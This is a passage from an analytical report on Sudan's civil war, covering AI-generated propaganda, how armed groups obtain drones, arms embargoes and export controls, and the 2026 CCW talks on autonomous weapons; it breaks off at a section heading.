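Not all the fakes favoured the RSF. A recording from April 2023 imitated the American ambassador, John Godfrey, describing a plan to make Sudan more secular. Its origin is unknown, though Islamist networks probably made it. A group that supports the army later circulated fake recordings of tribal leaders in Darfur backing the RSF.

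After the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025, AI-generated videos appeared to show its fighters terrorising civilians there. Small Wars Journal suspects the army's side of making them, but fact-checkers established only that they were false. The RSF did commit atrocities in the city, so the fakes could help the group dismiss real evidence. The army has used a similar tactic, once claiming that all recordings of the RSF's leader, Hemedti, were AI-generated and that he was dead.

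Propaganda like this could prolong the war by making a settlement less likely. Supporters who believe the other side's leader ordered a massacre have more reason to reject talks, and "Truce is treason" has become a popular hashtag. But nobody has measured the effect of the fakes, and both sides spread lies long before they had AI. Bashir's government ran an online unit against its critics from 2011, and the army and the RSF later worked together to spread disinformation.

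Only 28.7 percent of Sudanese had internet access at the start of 2024. False stories can still reach the rest by word of mouth, especially now that most of the country's independent news organisations have collapsed. In some RSF areas, people pay by the hour for satellite internet while RSF fighters watch what they do.

Much of the propaganda is also aimed abroad. The RSF posts mostly in English. One clip from a set of fake videos of begging Sudanese children got nearly 40 million views on TikTok. Foreign governments supply both armies and sponsor the peace talks, so a fake that changes opinion abroad could affect the war even if few Sudanese see it.

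## Where armed groups get drones: foreign governments or the open market

Controls on drones work only if they reach the supplier. Diplomats can press a government to stop sending missile-carrying drones to rebels, but that pressure does little to stop rebels from buying camera drones from shops that sell them to farmers and photographers.

Armed groups get drones from foreign governments, buy them or their parts on the open market, or build their own. Trainers, defectors and hired crews also bring them skills. Many groups use several of these sources at once, so where a drone comes from depends on the kind of drone as much as on the group.

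### The Emirates and the Rapid Support Forces

The United Arab Emirates' alleged supply of drones to the RSF is the best-documented case of a government supplying them to an armed group, though the UAE denies it. To prove the allegation, investigators have to show that drones reached the RSF from outside Sudan, that people in the UAE arranged the shipments, and that the Emirati government knew. The public evidence is strongest for the first claim, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

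Early evidence that the UAE was arming Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) consisted mostly of cargo flights to Chad. Shah and Cornish's *UAE denies sending weapons to paramilitary group in Sudan war* describes a leaked report in which UN experts found "credible" evidence that planes were unloading arms for the RSF at a Chadian airport several times a week. The UAE told the experts that the flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a hospital. Another leaked UN document noted that some planes had disappeared from radar and that some operators had links to past arms trafficking. But the cargo could not be verified, and the document called it "premature to infer" an arms network, according to Sudan Tribune.

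In April 2025 the UAE's ambassador to the UN said that the experts' latest report "does not make a single finding against the UAE" (Ciric 2025, *UAE says UN report clears it of Sudan war allegations*). Even if that is true, failing to establish what the planes carried does not show that they carried only aid.

The evidence became much stronger in July 2026, when *Exclusive-Boeings identified in Reuters report carried weapons for Sudanese paramilitary* (Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz, 2026) described a draft report by the UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan, which monitors the arms embargo on Darfur. The Panel found that Boeing 727s operating from N'Djamena, Chad's capital, had carried drones, weapons and fighters for the RSF. It relied on two eyewitnesses in Nyala, the RSF's air base, and on information from two UN member states. Reuters had separately used satellite images, phone data and a video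 to trace the planes to RSF hubs, which confirms the route but not the cargo. The finding on drones therefore depends on the Panel's four sources, which outsiders cannot question. A co-owner of the company that bought two of the planes called the reported landings false, "to the best of our knowledge".

In September the UN's Fact-Finding Mission reached a similar conclusion. Its chair, Othman, said a network linking the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had delivered drones, among other things, to Nyala and other RSF areas, according to UNOG Newsroom's transcript. The mission also matched equipment in RSF territory to earlier exports to the UAE. Sudan Tribune's list of the matches includes howitzers, air defence systems, radars and armoured vehicles, but no drones. The public physical evidence therefore links the UAE more strongly to the RSF's artillery than to its drones.

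It is harder to establish who in the UAE was responsible. Mcneil (2026), in *UN report details foreign networks fueling war in Sudan*, quotes the mission's finding that people and entities "operating from, registered in, or linked to" the country played a significant role. The mission does not say in this finding that the government ran the network.

The Colombian contractors provide the best evidence of official involvement. The Panel considered estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 men credible and said that a UAE-based security company had hired them. They set up a base in Nyala in March 2025 and operated drones during the siege of El Fasher. A witness told the Fact-Finding Mission that some had first trained for two months alongside RSF fighters at a military-style site in the Emirati town of Ghayathi. Human Rights Watch found that contractors had passed through Emirati military bases on their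 way to Sudan. A private company could hardly use such bases without some official knowing. But this evidence does not show who paid for the drones.

The UAE says it has supplied no arms and has complied fully with UN sanctions (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*). It also says it investigated the security company and found no mercenary activity in Sudan. Its denials continued into November, when PassBlue published *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War Is Met With a Long Denial* (2026).

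*Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026) collects several differing replies from other governments on the reported routes. On the Libyan route, a separate UN panel places an RSF rear base 75 kilometres from the town of Kufra, MyJoyOnline reports. The most serious claim about Ethiopia comes from the Sudanese army, whose spokesman said that four drone attacks since 1 March had been launched from the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar, according to JURIST's *Drones now leading cause of civilian deaths in Sudan* (2026).

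| Reported route | Who reported it | What it carried | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| N'Djamena to Nyala, by air | UN Panel on the Sudan | Drones, weapons and fighters | Chad says it is neutral and denies the allegations |
| Kufra, in south-eastern Libya | UN Panel on Libya and the Fact-Finding Mission | Weapons and foreign fighters | No substantive reply to the mission |
| Bosaso, in Somalia's Puntland region | Fact-Finding Mission | Foreign fighters and cargo | Somalia says it gave no permission but admits "gaps" in information from its regions |
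| Bahir Dar, in Ethiopia | Sudanese army | Attacks with drones supplied by the UAE | No substantive reply to the mission |

The first three routes rest on UN investigations, while the fourth is an accusation by one of the warring parties.

The Panel's report went to Security Council members on 13 July but was still unpublished in mid-October, when Britain called for its release. Amjad Farid, an adviser to Burhan's government, blamed Emirati pressure for the delay, according to a Sudanese state news agency report carried by allAfrica. Farid also accused Britain of inconsistency. The value of British export licences to the UAE in the category covering military aircraft and drones rose from £4 million in 2023 to £87 million in 2024. Those figures include crewed aircraft and do not show that anything reached Sudan.

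The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that people and companies in the UAE helped supply the RSF, including its drone force. It is also likely that Emirati officials at least allowed this. No public document shows a government order to send drones.

### The army's suppliers

Much less is known about how the Sudanese army gets its drones. ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as suppliers of drone technology. The best physical evidence, the Akinci wreckage described earlier, points to a Turkish manufacturer, but Sudan could have received the aircraft through a third country.

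Sudan's army has had less need than the RSF to hide its purchases, because it belongs to the recognised government. If an outside power cut off only one side's supply, the other would gain an advantage, which could shorten the war or only make it more one-sided.

### What groups buy

The broadest evidence on the open market comes from the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), written with Conflict Armament Research. Officials from 21 countries described how armed groups had obtained or tried to obtain drones.

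| Route | Countries reporting it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Buying commercial drones or parts | 14 |
| Smuggling across borders | 11 |
| Building or modifying drones | 10 |
| Supply backed by a foreign state | 8 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners | 5 |
| Capture from security forces, or recovery of drones they lost | 4 |
| Other | 4 |

Countries reported 2.6 routes on average, and the routes overlap. A quadcopter that a group buys abroad and smuggles home can appear under both purchase and smuggling. The survey also counts countries rather than drones, so a country with one seized quadcopter could count as much as one with hundreds of drone attacks. So the survey shows that buying is the most widespread route, but not that most of the groups' drones, or the most dangerous ones, are bought.

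The survey also calls for caution because its answers date from 2022 and early 2023, nobody checked them independently, and neither Sudan nor Libya took part. The UAE helped pay for the research and had its own reasons to worry about the subject, since a Houthi attack had killed workers in Abu Dhabi in 2022. The survey nevertheless asked about supply by foreign states, and more than a third of the countries reported it.

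Figueiredo's UNIDIR study of Africa supports the finding on purchases. Figueiredo collected incidents from January 2018 to June 2023 and found that armed groups mainly used commercial quadcopters, mostly to watch their enemies and film propaganda. Public sources contained little information about how the groups had acquired them, and the most useful information came from former fighters and people the groups had abducted. The conclusion that groups buy these drones is therefore partly inferred from the type of drone. Groups could probably get consumer quadcopters without help, but a foreign government could also supply them.

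### Tracing a drone's parts

Investigators at Conflict Armament Research examine and document weapons that security forces have captured, then try to trace them back through the supply chain. This can reveal where someone diverted a lawful sale, as with the European modules in Myanmar's drones.

Tracing has two limits. Investigators can trace only what they can recover, which excludes many drones that explode or fall in rebel territory. And the country that made a part is often not the country that supplied the group. Myanmar's army got its European modules through China, and the RSF's Chinese howitzers matched exports to the UAE. A foreign label on wreckage is therefore weak evidence that the named country's government supplied the weapon.

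Many drone parts also have civilian uses. In May 2021 officials in the Philippines stopped an export of 117 boxes of small motors that the exporter had declared for use in robots. They refused the licence because the motors were better than any civilian use required. Few cases are so clear, and one government with long experience of drone attacks told the UN researchers that none of the parts in a recent attack drone had been made for drones and that its engine came from a lawnmower.

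### The Houthi model

Yemen's Houthi movement combines all of these channels. It has benefited from its links with Iran (Dass 2025, *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*), but it also smuggles in parts and does not depend on receiving finished aircraft. It has become a source of drone expertise for other groups.

A representative of Yemen's recognised government, which is fighting the Houthis, described two seizures to the UN researchers. In April 2022 border officials found 548 propellers. In January 2023 they found 100 engines, each able to power an aircraft weighing 95 kilograms. If each drone needed one engine, that shipment could have supplied 100 fairly large drones. Officials discovered both loads only by searching the cargo by hand, so others may have got through.

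Supplying parts and designs for a group to build its own drones is harder to stop than delivering whole drones. Parts are smaller and look less suspicious, and a group that loses one shipment keeps its workshops and knowledge. But the sponsor still matters because its designs and advice save years of trial and error. Without them, a group with the same engines might build a much worse drone.

According to Dass, the Houthis also taught drone skills to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which has used armed drones since 2023. In September 2024, security forces in Puntland arrested seven men with commercial drones modified to carry explosives. The drones were probably on their way from the Houthis to al-Shabaab.

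A link between the Houthis and Sudan's RSF is more doubtful. A Washington Post article, reposted by Reader Supported News, described some RSF drones as strikingly similar to Houthi ones. The similarity could come from a common supplier, copying or a direct sale. Iran reportedly arms the RSF's opponents, so an Iranian-backed delivery to the RSF is less likely.

### How far drones have spread in Africa

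More than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Further south, attacks are fewer but have increased quickly. Figueiredo found no drone strikes by armed groups in data ending in June 2023, but the jihadist group JNIM began a series of armed drone attacks that September.

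Most of the dates below come from Dass. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism is the source for JNIM's early filming and for the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), an Islamic State affiliate in eastern Congo.

| Group | Main area | Watching or filming with drones | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM | Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo | 2018 | September 2023 |
| FLA separatists and allies | Northern Mali | No date given | July 2024 |
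| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | Nigeria and Lake Chad | 2020 | December 2024 |
| Islamic State in Somalia | Puntland | No date given | January 2025 |
| Islamic State in the Sahel | Mali and Niger | August 2022 | May 2025 |
| Al-Shabaab | Somalia and Kenya | January 2020 | None known by October 2025 |
| Islamic State in Mozambique | Northern Mozambique | May 2020 | None known by October 2025 |
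| ADF | Eastern Congo | March 2021 | None reported |

By October 2025, JNIM had carried out at least 17 armed drone attacks and the FLA at least 12. ISWAP used four drones with improvised grenades in its first such attack. In the deadliest attack on Dass's list, Islamic State fighters killed 64 soldiers at Eknewan, Niger, in May 2025. The fighters used one-way attack drones, but Dass does not say how many of the soldiers the drones killed.

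Dass counts nine African countries where armed groups have used drones, and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies also counts nine. But Dass's list omits Niger and Togo, where the same article describes attacks, so the total is at least 11.

The armed groups that moved from filming with drones to attacking with them took years to do so: JNIM about five, ISWAP more than four and Islamic State in the Sahel nearly three. They could already get quadcopters, so access was not the main obstacle. They may have lacked the skill to arm the drones, or a reason to do so before government drones began hitting them. At least 31 African states now have drones, which gives armed groups more to capture. ISWAP and al-Shabaab have both taken drones from government forces.

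### How skills travel

A third of the countries in the UN survey had seen armed groups cooperate to acquire drones. The report also cites research by Chávez and Swed, who found that the best predictor of a group adopting drones is having ties to another group that uses them. This fits Figueiredo's finding that African affiliates of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were the main users. The ties themselves might not explain adoption, since well-connected groups may also have more money and better smugglers.

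The effect of training is hard to measure in individual cases. Thirteen Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad area in late 2024, and ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack that December. But ISWAP had probably begun experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023, so the trainers may have turned a slow existing project into a working weapon.

JNIM began armed drone attacks in 2023. Hussein Ghulam, an officer connected with the FLA's drone operations, joined the group in mid-2024, and its drone activity has since increased. A single defector can probably help a group improve quickly once it has drones and people willing to fly them.

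If the Colombians left Sudan, the RSF would lose its most experienced crews, but its own fighters would keep some of the skills they had learned from them. The RSF would still need a supplier to replace its long-range aircraft.

### Mexico's cartels

Mexico's cartels rapidly increased their drone attacks, as described earlier, outside any civil war and with no foreign government known to be arming them. Of the five countries in the Americas that answered the UN survey, including Mexico, four reported that groups bought commercial drones, and four reported that groups built or modified them.

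Latin American criminal groups use drones to attack the state, each other and local people, and to watch smuggling routes. Cheap, short-range drones are enough for this. Cartels are also well funded and can trade across open borders, unlike rebels under siege. Myanmar's resistance relied on a similar market and suffered when China restricted it. The open market can therefore sustain a large drone campaign, but only while supplies keep arriving.

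### Which channel supplies which drone

The source depends mainly on how large and complex the drone is.

| Kind of drone | Main source for armed groups | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | Commercial purchase, often followed by smuggling | High |
| FPV drone | Commercial parts and local assembly, sometimes with foreign training | Fairly high |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | A foreign state, or local workshops with foreign designs and parts | Moderate |
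| MALE drone | A foreign state | High that a state is involved, lower on which one |

The entries at the two ends of the table are the most certain. Consumer quadcopters are on sale in much of the world, and groups with no known sponsor have them. MALE drones are not on open sale, and they need runways, control stations and trained crews. A group could capture one, but it would struggle to keep a fleet flying without help from a state.

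Long-range one-way attack drones are the hardest to trace to either foreign governments or the open market. Those of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) appeared at an airfield that foreign cargo planes use, which suggests delivery from abroad. The Houthis, however, have the parts and knowledge to build their own. If the RSF learned to do the same, pressure on its foreign backers would still limit its supply of medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones, but that pressure might no longer stop attacks on distant cities.

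## Export controls, arms embargoes and weapons treaties

Governments have two main ways to keep weapons out of a war. An arms embargo bans states from arming a particular place or warring party, while export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain products abroad. Both depend on governments to enforce them, which is a problem when the supplier is a government.

### The embargo on Darfur

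The UN embargo on Sudan covers only Darfur. Resolution 1556 of July 2004 banned arms supplies to "all non-governmental entities and individuals, including the Janjaweed", in Darfur's three states (UN Security Council, 2016). Resolution 1591 of March 2005 extended the ban to any other belligerents there, including the government's forces. The sanctions committee confirmed that the ban does not prohibit arming the government elsewhere in Sudan, in a clarification cited by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms transfers.

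The embargo therefore restricts the RSF much more than the army in the present war. The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, and its main air base is at Nyala, in South Darfur, so anyone who delivers drones there already breaks the embargo. The army can lawfully import drones through Port Sudan.

An arms embargo on one region is also hard to enforce against an army that can move weapons into it from the rest of the country. UN experts repeatedly found equipment in Darfur that had probably reached Sudan after March 2005. In 2010 the Security Council told states to make lawful arms sales to Sudan conditional on end-user documents stating who will use the goods and for what. These documents do not prevent the army from flying a drone into Darfur from a base outside it. Resolution 1591 also demanded that the government stop offensive military flights over Darfur, but UN investigators attributed the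 March 2026 drone strike on the Ed Daein hospital to the army.

Security Council embargoes bind every UN member, but each government has to enforce them on its own companies and officials. A Panel of Experts investigates breaches and reports to a committee made up of the Council's members. The Council can impose travel bans and asset freezes on individuals, but the committee selects those individuals by consensus, so any member can block a listing to protect a partner.

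The European Union's embargo covers all of Sudan, as the Brussels research institute GRIP notes, but it binds only EU members.

### The proposal for a Sudan-wide embargo

In September 2025 the UN Security Council renewed the Darfur sanctions for a year. During the debate, Britain argued that the sanctions should address "the growing use of mercenaries and drones" (Sudan Tribune, *Security Council extends Sudan sanctions for another year*, 2025).

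The United States took up the idea of a wider Sudan arms embargo on 24 August 2026. Its draft would have extended the embargo from Darfur to all of Sudan, stated explicitly that drones and related technologies were covered, added experts to the Panel, and required the Panel to work with the UN's other sanctions experts in the region, according to Radio Tamazuj's *U.S. seeks Sudan-wide arms embargo, including drones* (2026). The American envoy, Massad Boulos, said that more than 12 countries were giving the two sides military support, according to Dabanga's *US moots expanding Darfur arms embargo to cover drones*.

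The wording on drones would matter most for small ones. The existing ban on "arms and related materiel of all types" plainly covers a drone that fires missiles, but it is less clear whether it covers a camera quadcopter or a box of motors. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December* that the Americans also wanted to restrict dual-use technology, meaning products with both civilian and military uses.

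Denmark, Britain and France backed the draft, while Russia and China opposed it, allAfrica reported. The Council could agree only on short extensions of the existing measures. On 11 September it extended them to 9 October, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026). The United States then withdrew its proposal for lack of support, and on 8 October the Council extended the measures again, to 11 December, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026).

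### Would a wider embargo be fair, or work?

The UN's Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan has urged the Security Council to extend its arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country. One reason to do so is that attacks cross Darfur's border. Drones based there can hit cities on the other side of Sudan, and the army can use weapons it lawfully imports on the Red Sea coast to kill people in Darfur. With a national embargo, investigators would also no longer have to show where in Sudan a shipment ended up.

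Others put enforcing the existing embargo first. Somalia's representative, speaking also for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, called on outside powers to obey it, according to a United Nations meeting record. Sudan's ambassador also wanted the Council to keep the present measures and go after the networks that supply drones, and said that a nationwide embargo would equate the army with the RSF.

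Russia objected to the timing of the US push for a wider arms embargo on Sudan. Lederer (2026), in *UN extends partial Sudan arms embargo for a month while talks continue*, reports that Russia's deputy ambassador asked why the United States was pressing for it when the army had the advantage, but had not done so in 2023, when the RSF was threatening Khartoum. She said Russia would "not allow even a hint of broadening the restrictions". Boulos said the measures "do not seek to create any advantages or disadvantages" for either side.

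Russia has a point about the likely effect, whatever its motives. The RSF's main supply base is already under embargo, so a nationwide embargo would change the law mostly for the army. If the army's suppliers complied while the RSF's kept violating the existing embargo, the wider one would help the RSF. The UAE has itself called for a nationwide embargo (Massoud, 2026, *UAE urges UN Security Council to expand Sudan arms embargo nationwide*). That is consistent with its denial that it arms anyone in Sudan, but a backer of the RSF that did not plan to comply would likely make the same call.

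The army's suppliers may not comply either. Russia and Iran, which ACLED names among them, have defied international pressure over arms before. The army's chief, Burhan, played down the effect further sanctions would have.

The invented ending rates used earlier show how much depends on who complies.

| Who stops supplying | Government victory | Rebel victory | Settlement | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
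| Nobody | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 years |
| Only the army's backers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 years |
| Both sides' backers, with no effect on talks | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 5.7 years |
| Both sides' backers, and talks become twice as likely to succeed | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 3.6 years |

Boulos's argument depends on the last row. The United States wants an embargo to push both sides to negotiate, so the embargo has to do more than make it harder for either side to win.

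Bosnia is the best-known example of an arms embargo that favoured one side. In September 1991 the Security Council banned arms deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. When war reached Bosnia the next year, the ban applied equally to every side, but the Bosnian Serbs had inherited heavy weapons from the Yugoslav army. The Bosnian government had few and could not lawfully buy more, which left it outgunned.

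Drones could shorten such an imbalance. A one-way attack drone is destroyed in a single strike, so a force that depends on these drones needs constant deliveries. An embargo that suppliers obeyed would weaken its long-range attacks within weeks or months. Wearing down an army's artillery would take much longer, because a howitzer can fire for years if its owner has shells.

### Libya and Myanmar

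Libya's arms embargo covers the whole country but has failed. The UN Security Council imposed it in 2011, and in April 2026 unanimously extended the sanctions to August 2027, according to UNSMIL's *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026). The embargo bans arms exports from Libya as well as imports. The export ban is relevant to Sudan because UN investigators have traced weapons for the RSF through south-eastern Libya.

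Unlike the Darfur embargo, the Libya embargo lets states stop and inspect ships on the high seas off the Libyan coast if they have good reason to suspect a breach. In November 2025 the Security Council renewed this authority for six months by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, APP (2025) reported. The EU's naval mission, Operation IRINI, carries out such inspections and passes its findings to the UN's experts, according to a United Nations summary of that month's debate.

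None of this kept foreign drones out of Libya's 2019–2020 war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the embargo "totally ineffective" in its 2021 report and described the violations by the parties' state backers as blatant. The Security Council punished neither Turkey nor the UAE. Sea patrols could also hinder Turkey more than the UAE, because Turkey sent much of its help by ship while the UAE used cargo planes, which no naval mission can stop.

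The UN Security Council has been unable to agree on an arms embargo against Myanmar. Russia and China have both equipped the country's military, and each can veto a resolution. In June 2021 the General Assembly called on states to prevent arms from flowing into Myanmar, with 119 votes in favour, but its resolutions are not binding. Western governments have imposed their own embargoes, which make it illegal for European companies to arm the military, but no UN embargo bars Chinese or Russian companies from supplying it.

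### The missile regime

States can set export controls without the Security Council. Groups of supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each state then requires its companies to apply for a licence to export them. The lists are not treaties, and a government may approve a sale that its partners would refuse.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, has 35 members, among them the United States, Russia and Turkey. China, Iran and the UAE are not members, although China has promised to follow some of its rules. The regime was designed for missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but it counts drones too and sorts them by range and payload:

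- Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports.
- Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. Members decide case by case.

Range means how far the drone could fly one way on a full tank, ignoring the limits of its radio link. A drone that cruises at 130 kilometres an hour for 20 hours has a range of 2,600 kilometres, even if its crew can control it only within 300 kilometres. Almost every MALE drone therefore meets the range threshold, and payload decides its category. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms and falls in Category II, while the Akinci carries more than a tonne and falls in Category I. The Wing Loong II that the UAE sent to Libya has a listed payload of 480 kilograms, just under the Category I limit, though its Chinese manufacturer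 is outside the regime anyway.

The United States has loosened its reading of these rules. In 2020 it began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 it announced that it would review exports of large drones as it reviews those of crewed warplanes, rather than as missiles. The thresholds stayed the same because members can change them only by consensus.

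American officials argued that the old policy had let China and other competitors take the market. Critics feared that other members would loosen their rules in turn. The change probably matters little for the wars in Sudan and Libya, where the MALE drones have been mostly Turkish or Chinese. But it also makes it harder for Washington to ask Turkey to limit its drone exports.

### Wassenaar, China and catch-all rules

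The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include Turkey and Russia but not China, Iran or the UAE. Its munitions list covers any drone specially designed for military use, regardless of size or range.

A separate entry covers civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight. Drones that can stay up for at least an hour need a licence. Those that can fly for between 30 minutes and an hour need one only if they can also take off and hold steady in gusts of 46 kilometres an hour or more. The drafters had larger aircraft in mind. Top consumer quadcopters fly for more than half an hour, but many are rated only for weaker winds, so they do not need a licence under this entry.

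China's rules matter more for small drones than either group's, because the Chinese company DJI dominates the market. From September 2023 China required export licences for certain drone engines, cameras and radio equipment, and it temporarily required them for some civilian drones. A year later it lifted the temporary controls on some consumer models, but banned the export of any civilian drone if the exporter knows, or should know, that the buyer wants it for military use.

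That ban is a catch-all rule, which covers goods that are not on any control list. The exporter needs a licence, or must cancel the sale, because of what the buyer intends to do. Wassenaar members agreed in 2003 to apply such rules to unlisted dual-use goods when the authorities warn an exporter that the goods may be for military use in a country under a UN or regional arms embargo. Because this rule depends on an embargo, gaps in the UN's embargoes also leave gaps in export controls. If the Council extended the Darfur embargo to all of Sudan, more countries would have grounds to stop unlisted drone parts from going there.

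The EU's version has another gap because it defines military end use mainly as putting the product into a listed weapon, or using it to develop, produce or maintain one. That definition fits a part for an armed drone better than it fits a camera quadcopter that a soldier uses straight out of the box to watch a road.

### Four goods and where the rules catch them

The table shows how these rules apply to four goods. A flight controller is the small circuit board that keeps a drone stable by reading its motion sensors and adjusting its motors.

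| Good | UN embargo, where there is one | MTCR | Wassenaar | China's rules | Catch-all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALE drone | Caught | Caught, in Category I or II depending on payload | Caught as a weapon | Caught as a military export | Not needed |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | Caught | Caught, usually in Category II | Caught as a weapon | Caught as a military export | Not needed |
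| Camera quadcopter | Unclear | Missed, because its range is too short | Usually missed | Caught only if the exporter knows or should know of a military use | Sometimes caught |
| Ordinary flight controller | Unclear | Usually missed | Usually missed | Depends on its specifications and use | Caught if the exporter learns that it will go into a weapon |

On paper, the rules work best for the two large drones, but licensing can only stop companies from selling without approval. It cannot stop a sale that the exporter's own government wants, because that government issues the licence. Armed groups get MALE drones, which have the strictest controls, from states that can approve their own exports.

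The rules don't cover most of what armed groups buy for themselves. Governments could lower the thresholds to include quadcopters, but customs officers would then have to check a vast number of shipments to farmers, builders and photographers. Catch-all rules avoid this by restricting sales based on who the buyer is, but a seller who ships a flight controller to a shop in a neighbouring country may not know where it will end up. A buyer can also sign a false promise about where the goods will go, as the Chinese company that diverted European modules to Myanmar's army did.

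The rise in farm drone prices in Myanmar suggests that tighter controls can affect the trade without stopping it, but there they mainly hurt the resistance. Export controls favour recognised governments because governments, unlike rebel groups, can sign for licensed shipments.

### Research on past embargoes

Most research on embargoes predates cheap drones, and its findings on whether embargoes shorten wars are mixed. Abel Escribà-Folch, a political scientist, studied 87 civil wars for *Economic Sanctions and the Duration of Civil Conflicts* (2010) and found that economic sanctions tended to shorten them, with total trade embargoes having the strongest effect. Arms embargoes made military victory less likely. An arms embargo that does this without making a settlement more likely lengthens the war.

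Arms embargoes seem to have a better effect on violence. *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?* (Hultman and Peksen, 2017) found that in African civil wars between 1989 and 2005, imposed arms embargoes were associated with less intense fighting, and economic sanctions with more. The two studies are compatible, because an embargo could save lives each month and still leave the war with no winner. That would be a good outcome if it led to talks, but a poor one if the fighting then dragged on for years.

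Compliance with arms embargoes seems to depend on monitoring. Fruchart, Holtom and colleagues (2007), in *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, found that the targets' behaviour improved in about a quarter of the cases they studied, and much more often where UN peacekeepers were present. Darfur had a joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission until the end of 2020 but has none now.

Dominic Tierney's *Irrelevant or Malevolent?* (2005) argues that UN arms embargoes in civil wars often either change little or help the wrong side. The embargo on Libya supports the first claim, and the one on Bosnia supports the second.

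All of these studies are limited by the fact that the Council does not choose wars at random. It tends to act on severe wars, which could make embargoes look less useful than they are. It also avoids wars in which a permanent member is determined to protect one side, as in Myanmar, so the record leaves out some of the cases where an embargo would be most likely to fail. For Sudan, the earlier findings on foreign support are at least as relevant, and they give a reason to cut off support to both sides at the same time.

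### The talks on autonomous weapons

Embargoes and export controls restrict who may have a weapon. States have also discussed banning or limiting autonomous weapons for everyone, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has five protocols, each dealing with a type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

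In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it over the next three years. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

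The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, and without intervention by the person operating it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon. The new text requires only that they operate together. In a network where any of several sensors can pass a target to any of several weapons, nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon system. A scouting quadcopter might count as part of one just because its video could feed into an autonomous attack.

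The description also depends on what a system can do, rather than how someone uses it. This could help with disputed cases like the Kargu-2 in Libya. If that drone could choose targets by itself, it would fit the description even when a pilot flew it by hand. But investigators would need a drone intact enough to examine, and an update could add the capability after the sale.

The experts' description appears to exclude drones with terminal guidance, because the pilot selects the target. It also appears to exclude ordinary FPV drones and those controlled through fibre-optic cables. A ban on everything the experts described would therefore exclude nearly all the drones documented in Sudan, Myanmar and Mali.

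### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had drafted a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw a sign of broad support in a UN vote on 29 October, when 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which reports a count by Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for such a treaty.

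The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, at about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

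The change from "protocol" to "instrument" matters because a protocol would bind the states that joined it, while an instrument could be a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture. The decision does not specify which. Because the members must decide by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding result at the end.

Work will continue after the conference, but without a commitment to produce law. Reports describe this decision differently. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presents it as an agreement, though one that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

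Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the forum that requires consensus, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The text would be stronger, but the largest arms producers would probably not join. Their absence would matter more for targeting software than for mines, because a few advanced military powers are racing to develop the software, while stigma has discouraged even some states outside the mine treaty from using mines.

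### Can a treaty between states bind rebels?

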